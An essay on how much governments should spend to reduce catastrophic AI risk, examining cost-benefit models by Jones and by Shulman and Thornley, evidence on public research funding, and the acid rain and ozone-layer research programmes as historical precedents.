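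The model appears to go wrong by counting ten years of spending when it works out the effect and only one year when it works out the cost. The equation gives the published 15.8% if the cost is a single year's. With all ten years on the bill, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of output. (The row in which a year's output removes 80% of the removable risk only just fails.)

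Jones's broad conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is larger. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5% optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of output a year. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The correction matters more for the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100bn, about a third of 1% of output, "straightforward to justify". At a 1% risk and the baseline effectiveness, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety.

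### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about a much smaller amount of spending. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They rely mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if it is spread evenly. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

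Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400bn over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, this would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7m each, the bottom of the official range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27tn. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646bn, still well above the cost.

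Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a benefit worth about $517bn. The package therefore passes the test without counting benefits to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. They think the package is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 points. With that reduction, a life value of $11.8m and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

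Most of the money would go towards countering biological threats, for example through vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. Only about $10bn would go to AI safety research and governance. On the proposal's cautious values for lives and discounting, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The benefits of the pandemic measures are easier to estimate, because pandemics as bad as Covid happen about once a century. Covid may have cost the United States $16tn. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32bn a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

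The method also gives countries a reason to fund programmes jointly. On the cautious figures, a $1tn programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the benefit to Americans alone. Several countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid, provided that free-riding did not stop them from cooperating.

### The longtermist case

Longtermists are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. Many argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of future people from existing. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can be worth a huge sacrifice.

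Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies more sacrifice than a democracy would accept. A government that followed it strictly might build underground colonies whose residents never left, pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. Voters would remove that government from office. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have used for decades, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

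They also expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of what longtermists want. The best ways of preventing extinction, such as AI safety research, are also good ways of saving the lives of people alive now, and later measures achieve less because earlier ones have already removed some of the danger. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network had already halved the chance that an escape causes extinction, the same laboratories would reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

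Refuges in which a few people could survive and rebuild are an exception, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on refuges on how much voters are willing to give for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65bn a year on refuges.

The argument depends on officials continuing to put a value on lives, which they can stop doing. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing this for new rules on fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency called its earlier valuations too uncertain, although scientists know far more about deaths from dirty air than about deaths from AI.

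### How far to trust the sums

No global catastrophe of this size has happened, so the probabilities are judgements. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two guesses made in 2020: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century, and a 20% chance that it ends in disaster. Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of the question changed slightly. Some of the estimates include futures in which people permanently lose control to AI but do not die, and a calculation based on deaths should not count those futures in full.

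Even the low probabilities that sceptics assign can imply that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid the risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid risks of around 1%, which is near the bottom of the range of expert opinion. But they compare a world with the risk to a world without it, so the 10% is the most that complete safety could be worth, and no one is offering complete safety.

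The effect of a dollar of research is even less certain than the probability of disaster. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per person, and they assume it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same money lowers it by less than 0.005 percentage points. Neither figure comes from data. Jones tries almost every possible value, while Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000.

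Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's main scenario, which uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months and the regulator would have to break one of its promises. Better knowledge of what research achieves would therefore help regulators decide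 how strict a rule can be.

A small budget can be worthwhile even if a very large one is not. The world spends so little on preventing AI catastrophes (less than $100m a year, by Shulman and Thornley's estimate) that the most promising projects may still lack money. Under Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth billion, which probably understates the value of the first. Actual programmes are far smaller than $100bn. The US National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety research, which Shulman and Thornley consider promising, came to $20m in 2023, and Britain's commitments are also in the millions.

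"Spending" in these models also includes more than research. During the pandemic, the 4% was mostly business that people gave up. Jones lists safety research, slowing AI down, and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, as ways to reduce the risk. A rule that delayed a profitable model by six months would count as spending too, even if it cost the government almost nothing. The sums are therefore a limit on what society should give up for safety in total, and they don't show how much of that should go to scientists. Jones has also suggested that a tax on the chips used for AI could pay for the research, which would also make AI development more expensive.

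### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It noted that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It described the proposed third as comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable, and did not derive it from a cost-benefit calculation.

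A target set as a share of AI research spending is easy to remember and grows with the industry. But a government that spends little on AI research could meet it with a tiny safety budget, although the public's need for safety research doesn't depend on what its government spends on other AI projects. Most of the money would have to come from companies. Compliance would also be hard to check, because much safety research makes AI more useful as well. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the proposal with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. A share of computing power is easier to observe than a share of a research budget, but an inspector would still have to decide which experiments were about safety.

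Bengio and colleagues asked for regulation in addition to the funding, including inspections of advanced models, licences for the most dangerous ones, and rules that tighten automatically as AI reaches certain abilities. Some of the research they wanted, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, would make those rules workable. They argued that if the technical problems proved too hard to solve, governments would need much harsher rules.

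### What public money adds

These calculations all assume that a dollar of public money buys a dollar's worth of extra research. The best evidence on this comes from American medicine. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the fact that the National Institutes of Health ranks grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so research areas that happen to have more applications just above it receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising they are.

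The researchers traced the grants to scientific articles, and the articles to company patents that cited them. An extra $10m for an area led to about 2.3 more such patents. To test for crowding out, they also counted all company patents on closely related subjects, whether or not these cited the funded work. That total rose by 2.7. It would not have risen if public money had simply replaced private effort. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to five, but other methods gave similar results.

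Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This helps medicine as a whole, but is less reassuring for a funder concerned about one particular danger. Grants for AI safety might similarly help companies build more powerful AI. Companies also had a reason to follow up the medical research, because they could sell drugs based on it. A grant may still pay for useful work if nobody can sell the result, but companies are less likely to build on it.

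The money may also go into higher salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes to salaries. When the US government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose significantly, especially for the physicists and aeronautical engineers needed for defence projects. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no government money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research of their own.

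These findings are compatible, because the medical windfalls were too small to affect scientists' pay nationally. A few million dollars for a neglected question in AI safety would probably work the same way. A sudden programme of $310bn a year would raise pay, because it would have to hire from a small group of specialists whom AI companies already want. The returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found on non-defence research suggest that higher pay does not cancel out all of the benefit. But a government that wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety would get more for its money by increasing spending over several years.

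## Acid rain: ten years of research before a law

During the 1980s the US government spent more than $550m on studying acid rain. Congress had ordered the research to help it decide whether to make power stations pollute less. Congress made that decision in November 1990, before the researchers published their final report in 1991.

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from coal-fired power stations and motor vehicles, turn into acids in the air. It spread over whole regions partly because power companies had built taller chimneys to keep pollution away from nearby towns. By 1980 almost 60% of American sulphur dioxide came from chimneys more than 200 metres high, according to *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019). The pollution could then drift for hundreds of miles, so Midwestern power companies had little reason to pay for studies of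 distant lakes in New York or Canada.

### Twelve agencies and one report

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in June 1980 as part of an energy law. After the oil crisis of 1979, the government wanted power stations to burn more coal, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York, argued for a broad study of acid rain. The programme had ten years to identify the effects of acid rain and suggest ways to limit the harm.

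By 1981, scientists already knew a good deal about acid rain. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared seven assessments from Europe and North America, published between 1976 and 1981. In all seven, experts attributed acid rain mainly to human activity and accepted that it could travel long distances. Most thought it was harming life in lakes. The experts had little evidence of harm to forests, and they disagreed about whether anyone could trace the acid in one region to emissions in another.

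Twelve federal agencies took part in the programme. Its yearly budget rose from $17m in 1982 to $86m in 1987, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provided about 60% of the money over those years. Most of the rest came from the Departments of Energy, Agriculture and the Interior and from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

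From 1985 the programme had seven research groups, each led by one agency. Four followed the pollution from the chimney to the ground. The Department of Energy's group counted emissions and estimated the cost of reducing them, two NOAA groups studied how the pollution changed and moved in the air, and an Interior group measured what came down. The other three groups looked for damage to forests and crops (Agriculture), lakes and streams (EPA), and buildings and other materials (Interior), but no group studied human health.

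The programme's director had to combine all this into one assessment but had little control over the budget. The agencies mostly wanted to pursue their own research, whereas those studying the ozone layer in the same period were keen to produce joint assessments. John Malanchuk, who helped run the final assessment, told Oppenheimer and colleagues that several hundred scientists cared about their technical reports and had no interest in the policy document. The models also did not fit together. For example, one group's emissions figures were not in the form the next group's atmospheric model needed.

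### Research during a stalemate

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and opposed new controls. Riordan's *Acid Deposition* describes the deadlock that followed from the viewpoint of an EPA scientist who managed part of the programme. Members of Congress from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted a law to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations. Members from several Midwestern states that mined high-sulphur coal opposed it. They said that controls could cost $4bn a year for up to 20 years, and that scientists could not say how many lakes acid rain had damaged or how many more it would damage. Treaty talks with Canada broke down in 1982 over similar questions.

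The opponents had reason to doubt the evidence on lakes. Researchers knew of fewer than 180 acidic lakes in the north-eastern United States, and they had found them by looking where they expected acidic water. Nobody could safely extrapolate from these to the region's thousands of other lakes.

Those who wanted controls agreed to support more research on three conditions. Their opponents had to explain why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision, the research had to have a reasonable chance of closing the gap within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for it. The government met the third condition, more than doubling the programme's budget from $29m in 1984 to $65m in 1985. But none of the conditions required the opponents to accept controls if the research found serious damage.

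The administration also cited uncertainty when others asked it to act. The law allowed the programme's annual reports to recommend measures, but they never did. In 1986 the head of the EPA said the science was too uncertain for a decision on further controls. When New York and others petitioned the EPA to use its powers over pollution that crossed state lines, it refused, saying the data were inadequate. According to *Acid Rain Controls*, a chapter in a law book, the courts upheld the refusal for every petitioner except New York, whose case they sent back to the agency.

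The White House showed little interest in the programme's results. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that it set up its own committees when it needed information on acid rain. An internal memorandum to Reagan in January 1988 called changes in policy "premature and potentially damaging to our economy".

### Lakes, forests and buildings

The research did answer the question about lakes. A national survey that began in 1984 sampled lakes and streams chosen to represent whole regions. In the regions most sensitive to acid, 4% of lakes and 8% of streams were chronically acidic. Acid rain had caused most of this acidity.

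Forests became a priority after reports of dying trees in West Germany. The programme's spending on them rose from less than $1m in 1984 to more than $18m in 1986. In one set of experiments, researchers exposed seedlings to artificial acid rain and saw no damage until the rain was more acidic than most real rain. Critics replied that experiments on seedlings reveal little about mature trees, which also have to survive natural stresses and other pollutants. The final assessment reported no widespread forest damage, but said that acid rain added to other stresses on some declining forests. Crops seemed unaffected.

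Damage to buildings may have been the largest cost of acid rain. A draft assessment in 1985 put the cost of damage to buildings and other materials at between $0.7bn and $6.7bn a year, with a best guess of $2.25bn. It put the loss to anglers in New York's Adirondack mountains at no more than $12m. Reviewers criticised the formulas behind the buildings estimate, especially those for paint, stone and mortar, and the programme's director left it out. This was defensible, but it meant that Congress had no official figure for the damage.

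By 1987 the programme had also spent more than $27m on a computer model of the atmosphere, meant to settle whether halving emissions would halve the acid that fell. Chemists doubted it would, because some reactions in clouds depend on other substances that can run short. In the model, a 50% cut in sulphur dioxide reduced sulphur deposits by nearly as much. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reached much the same conclusion in 1983.

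### The 1987 interim report

The programme had promised its first assessment for 1985. That year it appointed a new director, J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had been head of research at the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Kulp thought the draft was too speculative and rewrote much of it. The interim report came out in September 1987. Its summary said that "some" lakes appeared to have become acidic and that no abrupt change was likely at current levels of pollution. Canada's environment minister called it "voodoo science".

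Nearly all of the summary repeated the report's scientific chapters word for word, so the dispute was mostly about what the programme had chosen to measure and emphasise. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe the choices that made the damage look small and the alternatives that Canadian officials and scientists preferred.

| Choice | Interim report's summary | Canadian critics |
|---|---|---|
| When a lake counts as acidic | At pH 5 or below | Below pH 6, a tenth as acidic as pH 5 |
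| How to express the damage | Share of total lake area | Number of lakes |
| Which lakes to count | American lakes | American and Canadian lakes |
| How to describe sulphur dioxide emissions | About the same in 1985 as in the late 1920s | More than 200% higher than in 1900 |

By the critics' measure, Quebec and Ontario alone had about 100,000 affected lakes. Some of the cautious wording came from the Department of Energy, which objected when drafts said that acid rain had affected "most" or "many" lakes. Oppenheimer had taken a side in this debate, as one of seven scientists who reported in 1985 that experts broadly agreed acid rain was doing damage in the United States. But the book also includes the programme's replies, such as its point that a change in a lake's chemistry is not necessarily harmful.

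Kulp resigned soon after the report came out. His successor, the meteorologist James Mahoney, had to design the final assessment almost from scratch with about three years left.

### What the 1990 law took from the programme

By then the politics had changed. George H. W. Bush became president in 1989 and supported a law on acid rain, as did George Mitchell, an influential senator. The Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 aimed to cut yearly sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level.

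The law capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and divided the total into allowances. Under the U.S. Code's *Acid Deposition Control* provisions, each allowance permits a plant to emit one ton. A plant needs enough allowances to cover its emissions and can sell any left over. Suppose removing a ton costs one plant $200 and another $600. If the first removes an extra ton and sells the spare allowance to the second for $400, each gains $200 and total emissions stay the same.

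The programme's clearest contribution to the law was its inventory of 1985 emissions. To set each plant's allowances, the government needed to know how much fuel the plant had burned and how much it had polluted. The U.S. Code takes past fuel use from the inventory for plants outside the electricity industry and for power stations that had not filed the usual form with the Department of Energy. It also uses the inventory to define each power station's 1985 emission rate. Without an agreed set of figures, the cap would have been harder to divide among plants.

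The programme had much less influence on the size of the cut. Mahoney argued for 12 million tons by 2002 in White House discussions while officials were drafting the bill. The target became 10 million tons by 2000 instead, which he thought was easier for everyone to understand. Malanchuk had heard that the number needed two digits to satisfy the Canadians. In 1981, the National Academy of Sciences had envisaged a cut of about this size. The programme compared cuts of 8, 10 and 12 million tons and found only marginal differences in their benefits, so its findings could support any of them. Its final assessment also projected that trading would lower costs, but Congress had chosen trading before the assessment came out.

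Congress stated in the law's opening findings that delay would harm current and future generations, and that controls on power stations should begin "without delay".

### Who was to blame

The economist Milton Russell chaired the programme's Oversight Review Board, whose members included Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's 1962 paper had explained why markets produce too little research. In March 1990 he asked Russell whether it was too late to bring in other people to help write the assessment, since the researchers had so little time and Russell had found them so lacking in policy sense. The researchers stayed in charge of writing it. The board, like the engineer Edward Rubin, judged the final assessment a failure because it came out after the law.

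Russell, in *NAPAP*, calls the programme "a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment" and says its influence on the law was "virtually nil". He thinks the programme should have prioritised assessing its findings as much as producing them, and should have explained them clearly and in time. He also blames politicians who wanted a law more than a full account of the issues.

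Herrick and Jamieson (1995), in *The Social Construction of Acid-Rain*, feared that people were drawing the wrong lessons from this failure. They argued that the usual criticism assumes politicians' needs are obvious and unchanging. In the mid-1980s politicians wanted to know exactly where each region's acid came from, and the programme built an expensive model to tell them. By 1990 they wanted a national cut in emissions that both parties could support, and the model hardly mattered. A faster report might have answered the question about regional sources just as politicians lost interest in it.

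This explanation fits the evidence better than Russell's on its own. The programme managed its reports badly, but the main facts behind the 1990 law had been available for years. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who include Jamieson, reach a similar view. They add that an assessment can influence a law informally before publication, as Mahoney's did to some extent.

### Costly delay or useful correction

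Malanchuk said that the government could have decided to remove the sulphur dioxide in 1982 or 1983, and that the years of research mostly strengthened the case for doing so. Other countries acted sooner. In 1985 Canada and 17 European countries signed an agreement to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level. By then Norway had finished its own eight-year research programme, which cost $16m.

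Defenders of the American programme can point to exaggerations that it corrected. A federal report in 1978 called the effects on American waters "catastrophic". In 1981 GAO found that both sides were overstating the evidence. Some claimed that acid rain was killing people, which no research had shown, while others denied that it did any damage. *No Pap* (1990), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took the finding that 4% of lakes were acidic to mean that acid rain "still isn't much of a problem". Kulp agreed, and thought the 1990 law too expensive for the damage it would prevent.

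The 4% figure was useful, but it was not enough to judge whether the law was worth its cost. That also depended on other kinds of damage and on how much Americans valued the lakes, which Riordan rightly calls a political question. The programme had dropped its estimate of damage to buildings and had no group studying health. Its 2011 report to Congress lists faster decay of buildings and harm to public health among the proven effects of this pollution.

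The research cost $550m, which would have paid for less than two months of controls if they had really cost $4bn a year. It could have repaid that cost quickly by showing that a much smaller cut in emissions would be enough. What happened to the lakes and buildings during the wait is the more serious question.

Some of the research was useful later. Congress kept the programme going after 1990 and asked it to report periodically on how well the law was working. *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, the White House science office's (OSTP's) summary of the 2011 report, says that emissions had fallen well below the law's targets, at a fraction of the predicted cost. The programme had predicted a cost of $2.5bn to $3.5bn a year, and later estimates were $1bn to $2bn. National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (2011) also says that the programme's research in the 1980s,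 together with the work of others, "culminated in" the law. That claim is hard to reconcile with Russell's "virtually nil", and the programme had an obvious interest in making it.

### Did the research replace a law?

Congress did not create the programme as a political substitute for regulation. Jimmy Carter, who signed it into law, called acid rain one of the country's most serious environmental problems and was also negotiating with Canada to reduce it. The programme's expansion in the mid-1980s looks much more like a substitute. It followed the defeat of attempts to pass a law, and the people who said more research had to come first were those who had opposed controls. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that some policymakers saw research funding as a useful way to postpone action. Critics now make the same charge about calls for more evidence on AI.

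It is much harder to show that the research caused the delay. Reagan and the Midwestern members of Congress also objected to the cost, and they could have blocked a bill even without a research programme. Britain, Poland and Spain also refused to sign the 1985 agreement, although none had a programme as large as the American one. Riordan suggests that politicians demand more scientific certainty when the public is more divided. If so, the calls for research were partly a result of the deadlock. But the programme gave opponents of controls a respectable reason for delay, and without it some of their colleagues might have been less willing to wait.

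A new president supported a law on roughly the same evidence that Reagan had found insufficient, which suggests that missing evidence had not been the real obstacle. But his support doesn't show whether Congress would have passed a law over Reagan's objections if the research programme had never existed. The answer matters because the programme's projections showed that acid rain would decline only as fast as emissions did. Each year of delay in reaching the law's full cuts would have added about 10 million tons of sulphur dioxide.

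## The ozone layer: research and treaty revised together

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any damage. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the most important of these gases, while scientists were still working out what had caused a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The protocol also required regular reviews of the evidence, and governments have repeatedly tightened its limits since.

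The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), popular because they neither burn nor poison people. By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC-powered aerosol cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, considered where all this gas would go. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they expected the molecules to last for 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the ozone. There, a chain of reactions would begin:

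1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO).
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine goes free.
4. The free chlorine attacks another ozone molecule.

Because the chlorine remains after each round of reactions, a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a Columbia University outline of the paper.

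Public money meant for other research paid for this discovery. The US Atomic Energy Commission had long supported Rowland's research on radioactive atoms and let him use part of his grant to study CFCs. Other scientists could test the idea fairly quickly because the government was already funding work on the stratosphere. Some researchers feared that supersonic airliners would destroy ozone, so the Department of Transportation had assembled about 500 scientists to investigate. In recollections held by the American Institute of Physics, one scientist says people knew so little about the stratosphere that they called it the "ignorosphere".

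### Research duties and an early ban

In 1975 Congress told NASA to study and monitor the upper atmosphere. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 gave research duties to other agencies, including NOAA and the EPA, and required regular reports. The same law let the EPA restrict anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger public health, so the agency did not have to wait for proof of damage. Congress did not include a similar power in the acid rain programme three years later.

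CFC manufacturers also paid for research. In 1972, two years before the warning, they set up a joint fund that supported measurements and laboratory work, much of it at universities. They pooled confidential production figures, which scientists needed to estimate how much CFC had reached the air.

But the industry also used the unfinished research as a reason to wait. DuPont, the largest producer, ran newspaper advertisements arguing that there was time to study the question before regulating. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. This was more than most opponents of regulation offer, but DuPont set no date and did not say what evidence it would accept.

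The US government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while much of this research was still under way. Aerosols had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. The ban cost little, because other propellants and pump sprays worked well enough and many customers had already switched. It did not cover refrigeration, foam or electronics cleaning, where replacements were harder to find.

### Deadlock and a hole

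The aerosol bans made it harder to agree on a treaty. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already banned aerosols and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community had already limited production capacity and preferred a treaty that did likewise, which would have let its factories increase their output because they were running below capacity.

Scientific estimates of ozone loss kept changing, so neither side could rely on them for long. The National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1976 that steady CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979 and cut it to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Researchers also struggled to detect a loss of a few per cent in the atmosphere, because natural ozone levels vary with latitude and season. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, charts a natural range of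 roughly 250 to 450 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Britain had been paying for measurements there since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors.

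| Date | Science | Law and industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | Molina and Rowland predict ozone loss; NASA begins its research programme | The United States bans most CFC aerosols |
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole (May) | Governments sign the Vienna Convention (March) |
| 1987 | NASA flies research aircraft into the hole (August–September) | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol (16 September) |
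| 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports (15 March) | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs (24 March) |
| 1989–90 | The treaty's expert panels publish their first assessments (1989) | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs by 2000 (June 1990) |

Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before scientists observed the ozone hole. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* mistakenly says this of the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators knew about the hole but did not know its cause.

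### Signing before the cause was known

By 1986 scientists had three main explanations for the hole, and each predicted different gases inside it. If winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, the hole would also contain other gases from the lower atmosphere. If solar activity was the cause, there would be extra nitrogen oxides. If CFCs were the cause, there would be far more chlorine monoxide than usual. The standard models could not explain such a large loss from chlorine, because they left out reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. These clouds help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, and a ring of strong winds keeps the air cold enough for the clouds to form (NOAA, 2026).

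An expedition in 1986 found a lot of reactive chlorine and little nitrogen oxide. The next year NASA flew two aircraft from southern Chile into the hole to take measurements. The flights were still going on when 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the hole had not fitted the models and might have had natural causes. The negotiators set the hole aside and relied mostly on predictions of what CFCs would do over the next century. Two weeks after the signing, the researchers announced their first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine because ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose.

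The treaty froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then required countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made free-riding less attractive. Benedick recalled "unexpected late controversy" within the American government, where the interior secretary had reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead.

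Another unresolved claim from 1985 was that a satellite had detected large ozone losses across the whole world. According to *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter in Edward Parson's history of the treaty, scientists resolved both this claim and the cause of the Antarctic hole in the year after the Protocol. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, compared satellite measurements with measurements from the ground. It found that part of the apparent loss came from a deteriorating satellite instrument, but that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by about 2% to 3% since 1969. It also concluded that chlorine from human activity was the main cause of the hole.

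In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise, and the company's chairman replied in early March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company had taken about 13 years to keep its promise and had opposed large cuts for most of that time.

### How assessments change the limits

Article 6 of the Protocol requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels must report to them before each review. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* lists the three current panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

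Governments can respond to new evidence in two ways. They can speed up the cuts for a chemical that the treaty already covers by adopting an adjustment, which binds every country in the treaty without another full round of negotiation and ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided that it includes enough of the countries affected. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

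The first assessments, in 1989, showed that the original cuts were too small. CFCs last so long that they would keep building up even if emissions were halved. Suppose the air contains 10 million tonnes of a gas that lasts 100 years, so that about 1%, or 100,000 tonnes, disappears each year. If factories and leaking refrigerators release 400,000 tonnes a year, halving that to 200,000 still adds 100,000 tonnes a year to the total. Emissions would have to fall by 75% to stop the increase. These figures are close to those for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, in the late 1980s.

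The science panel calculated that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the treaty. It also showed that two chemicals the treaty had left out, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, added a significant amount of chlorine. The technology panel reported that industry could stop using almost all of the main CFCs by 2000. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to phase out these CFCs by that year and added the two chemicals to the treaty. In 1992, after another assessment, they moved the CFC deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

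The 1989 assessments were only part of the reason for the London agreement. Before the panels reported, DuPont had already decided to stop making CFCs, and the European Community had called for a phase-out by 2000. The agreement's addition of two more chemicals is better evidence that the research informed the rules, because calculations of total chlorine showed why controlling CFCs alone would not be enough.

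Governments have kept up the reviews. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes a report by hundreds of experts. The executive summary is already out, and the full text is due at the end of the year. NOAA's schedule sets dates for several drafts and an outside review. The acid rain researchers also had a deadline, but no law required Congress to reconsider its rules when they met it.

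### Parson's explanation and its rivals

Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that organised assessments influenced the negotiations more than individual discoveries. Before 1985, American, British, European and United Nations bodies published their own reviews, and each government could quote the one it liked. NASA then helped organise a joint review with several of these bodies, involving about 150 scientists. It contained few surprises, but it gave everyone the same evidence that continued growth in CFCs could cause serious ozone losses. Governments could still disagree about how far to cut, but it became difficult to argue for unlimited growth. In 1986, after the review appeared, the main American industry group accepted the need for an international limit on growth.

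In Parson's account, the technology panels mattered even more after 1987. Their members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which replacements worked and could learn from one another. Their reports showed that faster cuts were possible. Research and regulation were complements in this respect, because the stricter limits that followed gave companies a larger market for replacements, and the next panel then had more progress to report.

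The effect of the joint review is hard to separate from other changes in the mid-1980s. An environmental group was suing the EPA to make it act, and the agency got a new head who took the problem seriously. An EPA analysis valued the treaty's benefits to Americans at more than 100 times its cost, mostly because it would prevent deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained from cutting its own CFCs even if other countries had done little.

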